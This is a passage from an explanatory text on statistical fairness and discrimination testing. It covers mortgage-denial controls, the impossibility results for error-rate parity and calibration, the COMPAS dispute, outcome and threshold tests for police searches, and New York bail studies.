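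A single number can also hide differences between levels of risk. Among low-risk people, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people, but among high-risk people the reverse was true. Which group fared worse overall depends on the weight given to each level of risk, just as the invented university's unexplained gap depended on the weights for its programmes. Officers frisked both groups more often than White people at every level of risk, so the weights don't change who fared worse in those comparisons.

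Finally, equal treatment at equal risk can still be needlessly harsh. Suppose officers frisked 90% of the people they stopped, regardless of race or risk. Risk-adjusted regression would show no gap, although most of the frisks would be pointless. If officers stopped mainly Black people, they would also subject mainly Black people to these frisks. Jung and colleagues say that New York's police could have found the same number of weapons with far fewer frisks by focusing on high-risk people, and that this would have spared minorities in particular. They add that American courts have mostly not settled whether disparate impact law requires the more efficient policy.

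### Mortgage denials, one control at a time

American researchers, journalists and lenders have argued for years about which controls belong in an analysis of mortgage denials. Nobody disputes that the raw gap is large, and Bhutta and colleagues put it at 9 percentage points between Black and White applicants. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) examined records of nearly all American mortgage applications and also found large raw gaps. Controlling for measures of creditworthiness reduced these gaps, but they were still big enough to matter economically.

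Lenders had long objected that studies based on public records omitted three things lenders rely on: the applicant's debts relative to income, the loan's size relative to the property's value, and the credit score. By 2021 the first two were public, and The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, included them in an analysis that held 17 factors fixed. Lenders were still 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar White applicants, according to the version of the story republished by News 12. If a White applicant had an 8% chance of rejection, a similar Black applicant would have a chance of about 14%, a gap of roughly 6 percentage points.

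The Markup had answered two of the lenders' objections but not the third, because the public records still did not include credit scores. This omission was serious because Black applicants have lower scores on average, so two applicants who looked alike in The Markup's data could look quite different to a lender.

Bhutta and colleagues, whose study began at the Federal Reserve, did have credit scores, as well as the underwriting software's recommendations. Putting their results beside The Markup's gives this sequence:

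| Held fixed | Gap in denial rates between Black and White applicants |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 points |
| 17 factors, without credit scores (The Markup) | 80% more likely, or roughly 6 points |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 points |
| The recommendation, credit score and other recorded risk factors | 2 points |
| The same, after allowing for unrecorded risk factors | Less than 2 points, exact size unknown |

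The Markup's analysis used different records and methods, so its place in the sequence is only approximate. The steps also don't measure how much each factor contributes, because the software bases its recommendation partly on the same risk factors that the next step adds. If Bhutta and colleagues had controlled for credit scores first, the scores would have accounted for more of the gap and the recommendation for less.

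In the published version of their study, Bhutta and colleagues estimate the remaining gaps for minority applicants at 1 to 2 points. They conclude that unequal treatment by lenders has played a smaller role in recent denials than earlier research suggested. Their evidence is better than The Markup's for judging how loan officers treat applicants, because it includes what the officers could see. But it does not show that The Markup was wrong to find a large gap among people with similar incomes and debts.

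Earlier research was more critical of loan officers. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarises a study of lending from 2009 to 2015, which found that lenders who dealt with applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants. Lenders that used algorithms showed no difference. The researchers calculated that discrimination by loan officers had denied loans to between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applicants. Government-backed institutions guarantee many mortgages, so a lender gives up profit when it rejects someone who qualifies for the guarantee. The researchers therefore inferred that rejecting more minority applicants must reflect human bias.

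This inference doesn't follow if lenders have other reasons for being strict. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders often impose tougher standards than the software does. A lender that applies such standards to everybody will reject more Black applicants if they have lower credit scores on average, even if its staff have no racial bias.

### Is a credit score a legitimate control?

An analyst must control for credit scores to find out whether loan officers treat Black and White applicants with the same finances differently. Officers see the score and rely on it, so an analyst who left it out would blame them for differences that existed before the applicants came to the bank. Bhutta and colleagues studied this question, so they were right to include the score.

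Like the diploma at Duke Power, a credit score is a step on the path from race to denial. It can carry the effects of earlier discrimination, such as in hiring, into the mortgage decision. But a score is meant to predict repayment, in which a lender has an obvious interest, whereas the diploma had little to do with the job. Leaving credit scores out altogether is therefore harder to defend, even in a study of disparate impact.

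The fact that a credit score predicts repayment does not justify whatever weight a lender gives it. Suppose a lender looks only at credit scores, although a record of paying rent on time also predicts repayment. Among applicants with a 95% chance of repaying, 80% of the White applicants and 50% of the Black applicants have a score high enough for a loan. The others have lower scores but excellent rent records. A regression that controls for the score finds no racial gap, because the lender treats applicants with equal scores equally. Holding the chance of repayment fixed at 95% reveals a gap of 30 percentage points. Limiting the comparison to "qualified" applicants above some credit rating would also hide the gap, because defining the pool is another way of choosing a control.

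Risk-adjusted regression would still miss a lender whose cut-off was too high. If the score captured everything about repayment, people with the same risk would get the same score and the same decision, however strict the lender was. The regression would find no gap even if a lower cut-off would let in many more Black borrowers at almost no cost. Jung and colleagues' method addresses only whether a policy's harm to a group has a justification. Under American law, whether another workable policy would do less harm is a further question.

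In Bhutta and colleagues' mortgage study, the software's recommendation is the closest thing to an independent judgement of risk, because lenders do not make it themselves. It is only a rough guide, since applicants with the same recommendation can still differ in risk. People who think a lender with a government guarantee should not demand more than the software does will see the 4.3-point gap as closer to the unjustified part, while those who think lenders may protect themselves against the remaining losses and costs will prefer 2 points or less. Evidence on what defaults cost lenders under the guarantee would help to settle this, but adding more controls to the regression would not.

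## What happens when groups have different base rates?

A credit score or a risk estimate stands in for something that a lender learns only later, which is whether the borrower repaid. Once the outcomes are in, an analyst can hold the outcome itself fixed and compare, for example, only people who did repay. Or the analyst can hold the prediction fixed and check how often it came true in each group. Both checks seem reasonable, but when the groups have different base rates, a model that makes mistakes can rarely pass both. (The checks also need a correct outcome for every person, which real records often lack.)

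### Error-rate parity, predictive parity and calibration

Let Ŷ = 1 mean that a model predicts the outcome Y will happen. For a lender predicting repayment, a positive prediction leads to approval, so Ŷ matches the decision D. For a court predicting rearrest, a positive prediction counts against the defendant.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with Y = 1 who get a positive prediction, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share who don't. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with Y = 0 who get a positive prediction. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive predictions that are correct.

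| Criterion | What the analyst holds fixed | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Error-rate parity | The true outcome | P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 1, A) and P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 0, A) |
| Predictive parity | A positive prediction | P(Y = 1 \| Ŷ = 1, A) |
| Calibration | The score, S | P(Y = 1 \| S = s, A), for every score s |

Error-rate parity requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, but some people care about only one of these. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, list the first as "equality of opportunity" and the second as "predictive equality".

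Calibration also has two versions. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires only that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also require the score to equal that frequency, so 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 must have the outcome.

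A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score above 0.5, and every approved applicant has a score of either 0.6 or 0.9. In one group half the approved applicants have a 0.9, and in the other a quarter do. Applicants with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups, but 75% of approved applicants repay in the first group and 67.5% in the second.

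### Equal error rates, unequal results

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 loan applicants, and the base rates of repayment are 50% in one group and 20% in the other. In both groups, the lender approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would not repay | 500 | 800 |
| Approved, would repay | 400 | 160 |
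| Approved, would not repay | 100 | 160 |
| **Selection rate** | **50%** | **32%** |
| **Correct approvals (PPV)** | **80%** | **50%** |

The lender meets error-rate parity exactly, yet approves fewer people from the second group, and those it approves default more often. The second group has fewer people who would repay and more who would not, so the same error rates produce fewer correct approvals and more mistaken ones.

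Chouldechova's formula ties these quantities together. In a group of N people with base rate p, a model makes pN(1 − FNR) correct positive predictions and (1 − p)N × FPR false ones. The ratio of false to correct positive predictions is therefore

(1 − PPV)/PPV = (1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)]

Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ by the same factor as their odds, p/(1 − p). In the example, the odds are 1 and 0.25, so the lender would have to cut the second group's false positive rate from 20% to 5% to make 80% of approvals in that group correct while still approving 80% of the people who would repay.

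*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two exceptions to the conflict, equal base rates and a perfect classifier. The second is slightly too strict. Suppose a lender approves half the people who would repay and nobody else. Its false positive rate is zero and its predictive value is 100% in both groups, whatever their base rates, even though it turns away many good borrowers. The result in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) also requires negative predictions to be equally reliable across groups, so only equal base rates or perfect prediction can satisfy every condition.

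### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people with Y = 1 have the same average score in both groups, and so do people with Y = 0. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof needs one equation per group. Let v be the average score of people with Y = 1, and u the average score of people with Y = 0. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the outcome, so the group's average score equals its base rate:

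(1 − p)u + pv = p, or u = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)

For base rates of 50% and 20%, this gives u = 1 − v and u = 0.25 × (1 − v). If u and v are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when v = 1 and u = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and the conditions no longer conflict. Giving everybody the base rate as a score would then meet all three conditions, although that score would be useless.

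The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to software. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) points out that a calibrated score with less error among people with Y = 1 must also have less error among people with Y = 0, which follows from the equation. Better prediction therefore reduces the conflict. If v is 0.7 in both groups, u is 0.3 in one and 0.075 in the other. If v rises to 0.9 in both, u falls to 0.1 and 0.025.

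### When equal selection rates conflict with the other criteria

A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates is

(p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR)

In the lending example, this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the 18-point gap in the table. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR = FPR, in which case the lender approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate and does no better than random selection.

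*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates this with an invented bank that selects mortgage applications for a closer look. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers who apply would repay on time, but only a tenth of the 2,000 younger workers would. The figures below are for experienced workers first, then younger workers.

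| Method | Selection rates | True positive rates | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Equal error rates | 43%, 34% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| Equal selection rates | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% |

The last method gives both groups the same selection rate, both overall and among borrowers who would repay. But among those who would not repay, it selects younger workers two and a half times as often as experienced workers. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking for a difference in base rates before relying on equal selection rates.

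Equal average scores conflict with calibration because each group's average calibrated score equals its base rate. For yes-or-no decisions, equal selection rates and predictive parity can hold together, but the groups' true positive rates then differ. The lender could approve 20% of each group, and 80% of those approved in each group would repay. It would then approve 32% of the people who would repay in the first group and 80% of those in the second.

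### The COMPAS dispute

These results grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a program sold by the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly when deciding whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with criminal records for the following two years, treating a score of 5 or more as "higher risk". These are the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, with rates calculated from them:

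| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| **Base rate** | **51%** | **39%** |
| **False positive rate** | **45%** | **23%** |
| **False negative rate** | **28%** | **48%** |
| **Positive predictive value** | **63%** | **59%** |

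ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher-risk label. Among people with a new arrest, White defendants were much more likely to have a low-risk label. Northpointe replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Black defendants with a higher-risk label were arrested again somewhat more often than White defendants with the same label, so by this measure COMPAS slightly understated Black defendants' risk.

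Both calculations were right, and ProPublica had published the figures for both. They divided the same counts by different totals. The 805 Black defendants mistakenly labeled higher risk were 45% of Black defendants with no new arrest, but 37% of Black defendants labeled higher risk. The 349 White defendants mistakenly labeled higher risk were 23% of White defendants with no new arrest and 41% of White defendants labeled higher risk.

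The pattern can arise even if a score is accurate and a court treats everyone with the same risk alike. Suppose every defendant has either a 60% or a 20% chance of a new arrest, and the court labels only the 60% people as higher risk. One group has 500 people at each level, and the other has 200 at 60% and 800 at 20%. In both groups, 60% of the people labeled higher risk are arrested again. In the first group, 200 of the 600 people with no new arrest were labeled higher risk, a false positive rate of 33%. In the second, 80 of 720 were, a rate of 11%. The first group's rate is higher because more of its members were at high risk but happened not to be arrested.

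In Broward County, the difference in base rates explains much, but not all, of the gap in false positive rates. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for White defendants. By Chouldechova's formula, this is the product of three Black-to-White ratios: 1.63 for the odds of a new arrest, 0.85 for the ratio of mistaken to correct high-risk labels, and 1.38 for the true positive rate. So part of the gap arose because, among defendants who went on to have a new arrest, COMPAS labeled a larger share of Black defendants than of White defendants high risk.

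Northpointe accused ProPublica of ignoring base rates. *Technical Response to Northpointe* said that ProPublica had accounted for them statistically. Its regression controlled for age, sex, earlier crimes and whether the person was arrested again, and Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. But this doesn't rule out Northpointe's explanation that the gap comes from different base rates. Among people with the same later outcome, a calibrated score tends to be higher in the group with the higher base rate. Controlling for age and earlier crimes would remove that difference only if those variables captured everything relevant in the score, and COMPAS also draws on a questionnaire.

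Chouldechova reached a similar result by different reasoning. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and 1.7 times as high after controlling for age, sex, earlier crimes and the seriousness of the charge. Chouldechova showed that if a higher-risk label added a year in custody, Black defendants with no new arrest would be held an average of 2.6 months longer than their White counterparts, a gap that predictive parity does not prevent.

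Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many people with new arrests in its two-year data. This inflated the base rates and predictive values. It did not affect the error rates in the same way, because ProPublica calculated those separately for people with and without a new arrest.

The same conflict exists between men and women. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) notes that the base rates of men and women in criminal justice differ far more than those of any racial groups. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men with a high-risk score reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women with a high-risk score, so COMPAS wasn't calibrated by sex. Downey (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated that giving men and women the same predictive values would require cut-offs of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. The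 false positive rates would then be 39% for men and 9% for women.

### How much do the theorems rule out?

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. A score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups' base rates are almost equal. In most real cases, then, the violations can't all be very small, but people might be willing to accept moderate ones. A court or lender would then need to know how far it must relax one condition to come closer to meeting another.

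Chouldechova worked this out for COMPAS. If Northpointe lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to 23% while keeping their predictive value at the White level of 59%, their false negative rate would have to rise from 28% to about 70%, which would make the score nearly useless for them. Letting the predictive values differ would be much easier. If Black defendants had the same error rates as White defendants, 70% of their higher-risk labels would be correct, against 59% for White defendants. Chouldechova found that even small differences in predictive value allow a wide range of error rates, and thought that allowing such differences might be best in some cases.

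A court could equalize false positive rates by using a higher cut-off for Black defendants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* shows the method on a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the first group's, and gives it a false negative rate of 26.6%. But two people with the same score can then get different decisions because of their group, which looks like direct discrimination.

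*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids the impossibility by requiring calibrated scores but equal error rates only in the decisions based on them. The lender with base rates of 50% and 20% can already meet both conditions. In the first group, 80% of the approved applicants and 20% of the refused ones would repay. In the second, the figures are 50% and 6%. If the lender used these percentages as scores, the scores would be calibrated, and a single threshold of 40% would reproduce its decisions, which have equal error rates. Predictive parity and the condition of equal average scores would still fail.

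This only works if the threshold suits the lender. A lender that needed a 70% chance of repayment to break even would refuse everybody in the second group. With finer scores, it could probably find some people in that group above 70%, but then the error rates might not be equal.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a precise limit for selection rates and error rates. For yes-or-no decisions, it says that in each group

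selection-rate gap + error-rate gap ≥ base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

where the error-rate gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The invented lender is exactly at the limit, since 18 points plus 0 equals 30 points times 0.6. COMPAS was nowhere near it. With a base-rate gap of 12 points and a TPR − FPR of at most 0.29, the two gaps had to add up to at least 3.5 points. They actually came to 45, made up of 24 points in selection rates and 21 in false positive rates.

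So the base-rate difference did not force COMPAS to have both gaps nearly that large. A score that told the two outcomes apart as well as COMPAS did could have had equal error rates and a gap of only about 3.5 points in the share of people labelled higher risk. Its predictive values would then have differed between the groups, like the 70% and 59% above. Anyone who says that mathematics made ProPublica's findings inevitable is assuming that predictive parity had to take priority.

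Smola and Smola also tested how close decision rules can get to the limit, using income data, COMPAS data and California census records. Exact error-rate parity reduced accuracy only in the group whose outcomes were easier to predict. This is a drawback because the rule achieves parity by making predictions worse for that group without improving them for the other.

Their broader theorem is that no finite list of tests can certify a model as fair. It depends on a demanding idea of fairness, under which any difference between the groups' data could count as unfair. Most people would not object to two groups of borrowers having different favourite colours, so a model that passed every test they cared about might satisfy them. The theorem is still a good reason to ask which tests a developer chose and which it left out.

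### When the base rates reflect past injustice

All of these criteria take the base rates as given. Suppose the second group's base rate would also have been 50%, but years of discrimination by employers lowered its members' incomes and reduced the rate to 20%. Repayment, like a credit score, then reflects that earlier discrimination, which affects the lender's decision.

Here the records are correct, and fewer people in the second group would repay. In other cases, the groups differ only in the records, for instance because police are more likely to catch offenders from one group.

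Holding repayment fixed hides the disadvantage, just as holding the diploma fixed does at Duke Power. If the lender keeps a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% for both groups, it satisfies error-rate parity, yet the second group gets 320 loans instead of 500. When the lender refuses people who can't repay now but would have repaid if employers had treated them fairly, those refusals count as correct.

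Predictive parity does show a gap in this example, but in the opposite direction. Half of the second group's borrowers default, compared with a fifth of the first group's, so the lender appears too generous to the group that suffered the discrimination. Closing this gap by cutting the second group's false positive rate to 5% would reduce its selection rate from 32% to 20%. Calibration shows no problem if the scores are accurate, because a forecast can be accurate whatever caused the low base rate.

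The selection rates show the 18-point gap, but not whether the lender or the earlier employers caused it. Closing the gap can also hurt the people it is meant to help. If the lender approved 50% of the second group, at least 300 of those 500 borrowers would be unable to repay, since only 200 people in the group could. In the first group, 100 borrowers would default. The selection rates would then be equal, but many more people in the second group would have bad debts and damaged credit. A grant or a smaller loan might help them more, but comparing approval rates would not show that.

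## What if outcomes are recorded only for some people, or recorded wrongly?

An analyst needs to know everyone's outcome to check error-rate parity. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but never whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because outcome data exist only for people who received a certain decision. Courts face it too, since they can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released. Other records include an outcome for everyone, but the wrong one, such as arrests instead of crimes.

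### Missing outcomes

A lender can still compare selection rates, which don't involve outcomes, and repayment rates among approved applicants. But it can't work out its true positive rate, the share it approved of all applicants who would repay. Suppose it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 630 of them repay. Its true positive rate is 100% if none of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid, and 68% (630 of 930) if all of them would have. The records are consistent with both extremes and everything in between. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how much such records can establish about the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its fairness.

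Testing a new model only on past borrowers can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 600 people in each group would repay a loan. Of these, 450 in the comparison group and 180 in the protected group have long credit histories, and the rest have short ones. In both groups, the model approves 90% of the good borrowers with long histories and 30% of those with short ones. Its true positive rate is therefore 75% for the comparison group and 48% for the protected group. But if the bank used to lend only to people with long histories, the true positive rate among past borrowers is 90% for both groups, and the test doesn't show the 27-point gap.

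*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes using a second model to predict the missing outcomes. The method is only as good as those predictions. The bank in the example has never lent to anyone with a short history, so it has no outcomes from that group to check the predictions against.

### Becker's outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which needs outcomes only for approved applicants. He reasoned that a lender prejudiced against Black applicants will lend to them only when they are exceptionally safe, so its Black borrowers will repay more often than its White borrowers. In policing, the test compares hit rates, the share of searches that find something illegal. A lower hit rate for Black drivers suggests that officers search them on weaker evidence. An analyst can use the test without knowing everything the lender or officer saw.

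The outcome test's weakness is that prejudice changes the cutoff, which affects applicants near it, while the records show an average over everyone above it. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with two easily distinguishable types of applicant in each group. White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. If a lender approves everyone with at least a 90% chance, regardless of race, 95% of its White borrowers and 99% of its Black borrowers will repay. An analyst using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the lender held Black applicants to a higher standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

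The same problem can hide real discrimination. Suppose every White applicant has a 99% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 97% or a 93% chance. A lender that requires at least a 90% chance from White applicants and 95% from Black applicants will reject the Black applicants with a 93% chance, even though they meet the standard for White applicants. Yet its White borrowers will repay more often than its Black borrowers, 99% versus 97%, so the outcome test will indicate discrimination against White applicants.

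### The threshold test

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, tried to estimate the search thresholds themselves, using 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. In their model, an officer judges how likely a stopped driver is to be carrying contraband, such as drugs or a weapon, and searches if that chance is above a threshold, which can differ by department and by the driver's race. Among the stopped drivers of each race in each department, the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape is set by its average and spread. The search rate is the share of these drivers whose chance is above the threshold, and the hit rate is the average chance among those searched.

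Each race in each department therefore has three unknowns (average, spread and threshold) but only two recorded numbers, the search rate and the hit rate. Simoiu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case in which officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. Thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers would produce these figures, and would mean discrimination against red drivers. If the chances for blue drivers were more spread out, thresholds of 30% and 25% would produce the same figures, but would mean discrimination against blue drivers.

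To get a single answer, Simoiu and colleagues assumed that race shifts the average and the spread in the same way in every department. With four racial groups and 100 departments, this cuts the unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 search and hit rates in the data. The model also needs prior distributions, which are starting assumptions about which values are plausible. These were the results:

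| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

By these estimates, officers needed about half as much suspicion to search Black and Hispanic drivers as to search White drivers. For Asian drivers, the hit rate alone suggests discrimination, but the estimated search threshold is close to the one for White drivers.

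The outcome test and the threshold test led to opposite conclusions in Raleigh. Officers there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of White drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. The outcome test therefore suggests that officers searched White drivers on weaker evidence. The threshold test estimated that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of contraband was above 6% and White drivers when it was above 9%, because it estimated that far more Black drivers had a high chance of carrying contraband. Simoiu and colleagues admit that it is hard to know which test is right. Their best evidence for the threshold test is that stops of Black drivers were three times as likely as stops of White drivers to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband. Such searches succeed about half the time, so they would raise the hit rate for Black drivers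 even if the threshold stayed the same.

The model reproduced the actual search rates almost perfectly and the hit rates fairly well. But quite different thresholds can fit the same rates, so this fit is weaker support than it seems. Jung and colleagues object that the test's result depends partly on the prior distributions and the form of the model. They also think the test is too technical for many people who would need to use it.

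### Using both tests together

A newer method, the "robust outcome test", needs only the search and hit rates. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) conclude that a lender discriminates against a group when it approves the group less often and the group's borrowers repay more often. Otherwise, they don't conclude that it discriminates against that group. They proved that the test is right under one main assumption, which is that the protected group's share of applicants with a given chance of repayment either keeps rising or keeps falling as that chance rises.

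The proof starts with a lender whose cutoff for the protected group is no higher than for everyone else. Under the assumption, one group is consistently stronger than the other. If the protected group is stronger, the lender must approve it at least as often, and if it is weaker, its approved borrowers can't repay more often. So the protected group can have both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate only if it faces a higher cutoff.

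The assumption can fail when one group's risk is easier to judge. In a preprint, Gaebler and Goel (2024) describe a lender that approves anyone whose chance of repaying meets a 50% cutoff. It approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other. Among those approved, 62% of the first group and 67% of the second repay. Both tests wrongly suggest discrimination because the second group's chances of repaying are more spread out.

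Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption against estimated risks in lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions, and found it approximately true in all four. In simulations based on those risks, the robust test's conclusive results were nearly always correct. They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. The results pointed to discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and were inconclusive in nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test would have pointed to discrimination against White people in about a third of the agencies.

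Goel also co-wrote the threshold-test paper, which described the kind of case in which the robust test fails as "quite ordinary". The two papers therefore differ on how often one group's risk is much easier to judge than another's. The later paper has evidence from four fields, but the Californian records were too incomplete to check the assumption there. The Californian results are good evidence of a widespread pattern but weaker evidence about any one agency. The robust test also does not estimate the size of the discrimination, and it often misses moderate discrimination when base rates differ a lot.

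Other researchers have adapted these ideas. Shea (2023), in *Testing for Racial Bias in Police Traffic Searches*, calculates upper and lower limits on individual officers' bias instead of a single estimate. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) applies a version of the robust test to peer review, using later signs of a paper's quality as the outcome.

### Bail decisions in New York

Researchers can sometimes use random variation to estimate the missing outcomes. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied which defendants New York City judges released before trial between 2008 and 2013. They compared White and Black defendants with the same "misconduct potential", meaning whether the person would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime if released. Nobody can observe this for defendants the judges kept in jail.

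New York assigns judges to shifts by rotation, so whether a defendant gets a strict or a lenient judge is close to random for people arrested at the same time and place. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants in each racial group would be close to the group's average risk. No judge does this, but some release 85% or more. Arnold and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, separately by race, and extended the curves to a release rate of 100%. They estimated an average risk of 34.6% for White defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

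These two numbers are enough to work out the missing error rates. Take an invented judge who releases 77% of White defendants and 70% of Black defendants, of whom 27% and 34% then commit misconduct:

| Per 100 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 20.8 | 23.8 |
| **Release rate, those who would commit misconduct** | **60%** | **55%** |
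| Would not commit misconduct | 65.4 | 56.4 |
| Released without misconduct | 56.2 | 46.2 |
| **Release rate, those who would not** | **86%** | **82%** |

Arnold and colleagues average the gaps in the two release rates, weighting them by the overall risk of misconduct. If the groups are the same size, the result for this judge is about 4.6 points, compared with a raw gap of 7.

For the city's real judges, the raw gap was 6.8 points, and the gap among defendants with the same misconduct potential was 4.2 points. Arnold and colleagues therefore attribute 62% of the raw gap to the disparate impact of judges' decisions and the rest to the difference in average risk. This is their most conservative estimate. Also controlling for criminal history and type of crime would have reduced the 4.2-point gap by 0.7 points. They regard that reduction as included-variable bias because a criminal record can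 reflect discrimination by the police.

The method depends on the curves continuing smoothly beyond the most lenient judges, and the results held up when the researchers extended the curves in different ways. There is a more serious dispute about what the 4.2 points mean. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, point out that error rates suffer from infra-marginality too. They imagine a judge who knows that each defendant has either a 10% or a 40% risk of misconduct, and who detains only the 40% people. There are 30 of these among 100 defendants in one group and 40 among 100 in the other. The judge treats people with the same risk identically, but the figures differ:

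| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 70% | 60% |
| Released, among those who would not commit misconduct | 63 of 81 (78%) | 54 of 78 (69%) |
| Released, among those who would | 7 of 19 (37%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |

By Arnold and colleagues' measure, nearly 9 of the 10 points in the raw gap are disparate impact. The judge could reduce this figure only by detaining some low-risk people or releasing some high-risk ones.

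Arnold and colleagues intended their measure to include gaps that arise from accurate predictions. They hold fixed what defendants would do, while Grossman and colleagues hold fixed the risk a judge could see at the time. The 62% shows how unequally New York treated Black and White defendants who would have behaved the same way, but it can't show that judges used a double standard. To test for that, Arnold and colleagues use a separate model of how judges decide, which requires stronger assumptions. With it, they found evidence of both racial bias and the use of race to predict risk.

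### Algorithms trained without race

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used the same approach to test an algorithm that recommends whom to release. They started with about 595,000 New York cases, trained the algorithm only on those in which judges had released the defendant, and left out race, ethnicity and gender. When set to release 73% of defendants, as judges did, the algorithm recommended release for White defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the gap was 7.9 points, or 76% of the raw gap. A simpler model based on a widely used risk assessment had a gap of 6.7 points.

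Most of this inequality was among defendants who would commit misconduct, a group in which the algorithm released a larger share of White defendants. The gap among defendants who would not commit misconduct was too small to distinguish from chance, so an auditor who compared release rates only in that group could have missed the inequality.

Arnold and colleagues also calculated the gap using released defendants alone, and the result was 1.2 points lower. Selective labels therefore changed the estimate little here, probably because judges had released nearly three quarters of defendants. The error could be much larger for a lender or employer that rejects most applicants.

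A later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), shows how to remove such gaps from linear models, which add up weighted inputs. If Γₖ is the racial gap in input k among people with the same misconduct potential, and βₖ is the weight on that input, the gap in risk scores is

Δ = Σ Γₖβₖ

Suppose 40% of Black defendants and 30% of White defendants with the same misconduct potential have a felony conviction, and a conviction adds 20 points to the score. This input raises Black defendants' scores by an average of 2 points relative to those White defendants. The method subtracts the 0.1 gap from the conviction variable for every Black defendant, does the same for the other inputs, and refits the model. Random assignment of judges makes it possible to estimate the gaps even though many outcomes are missing.

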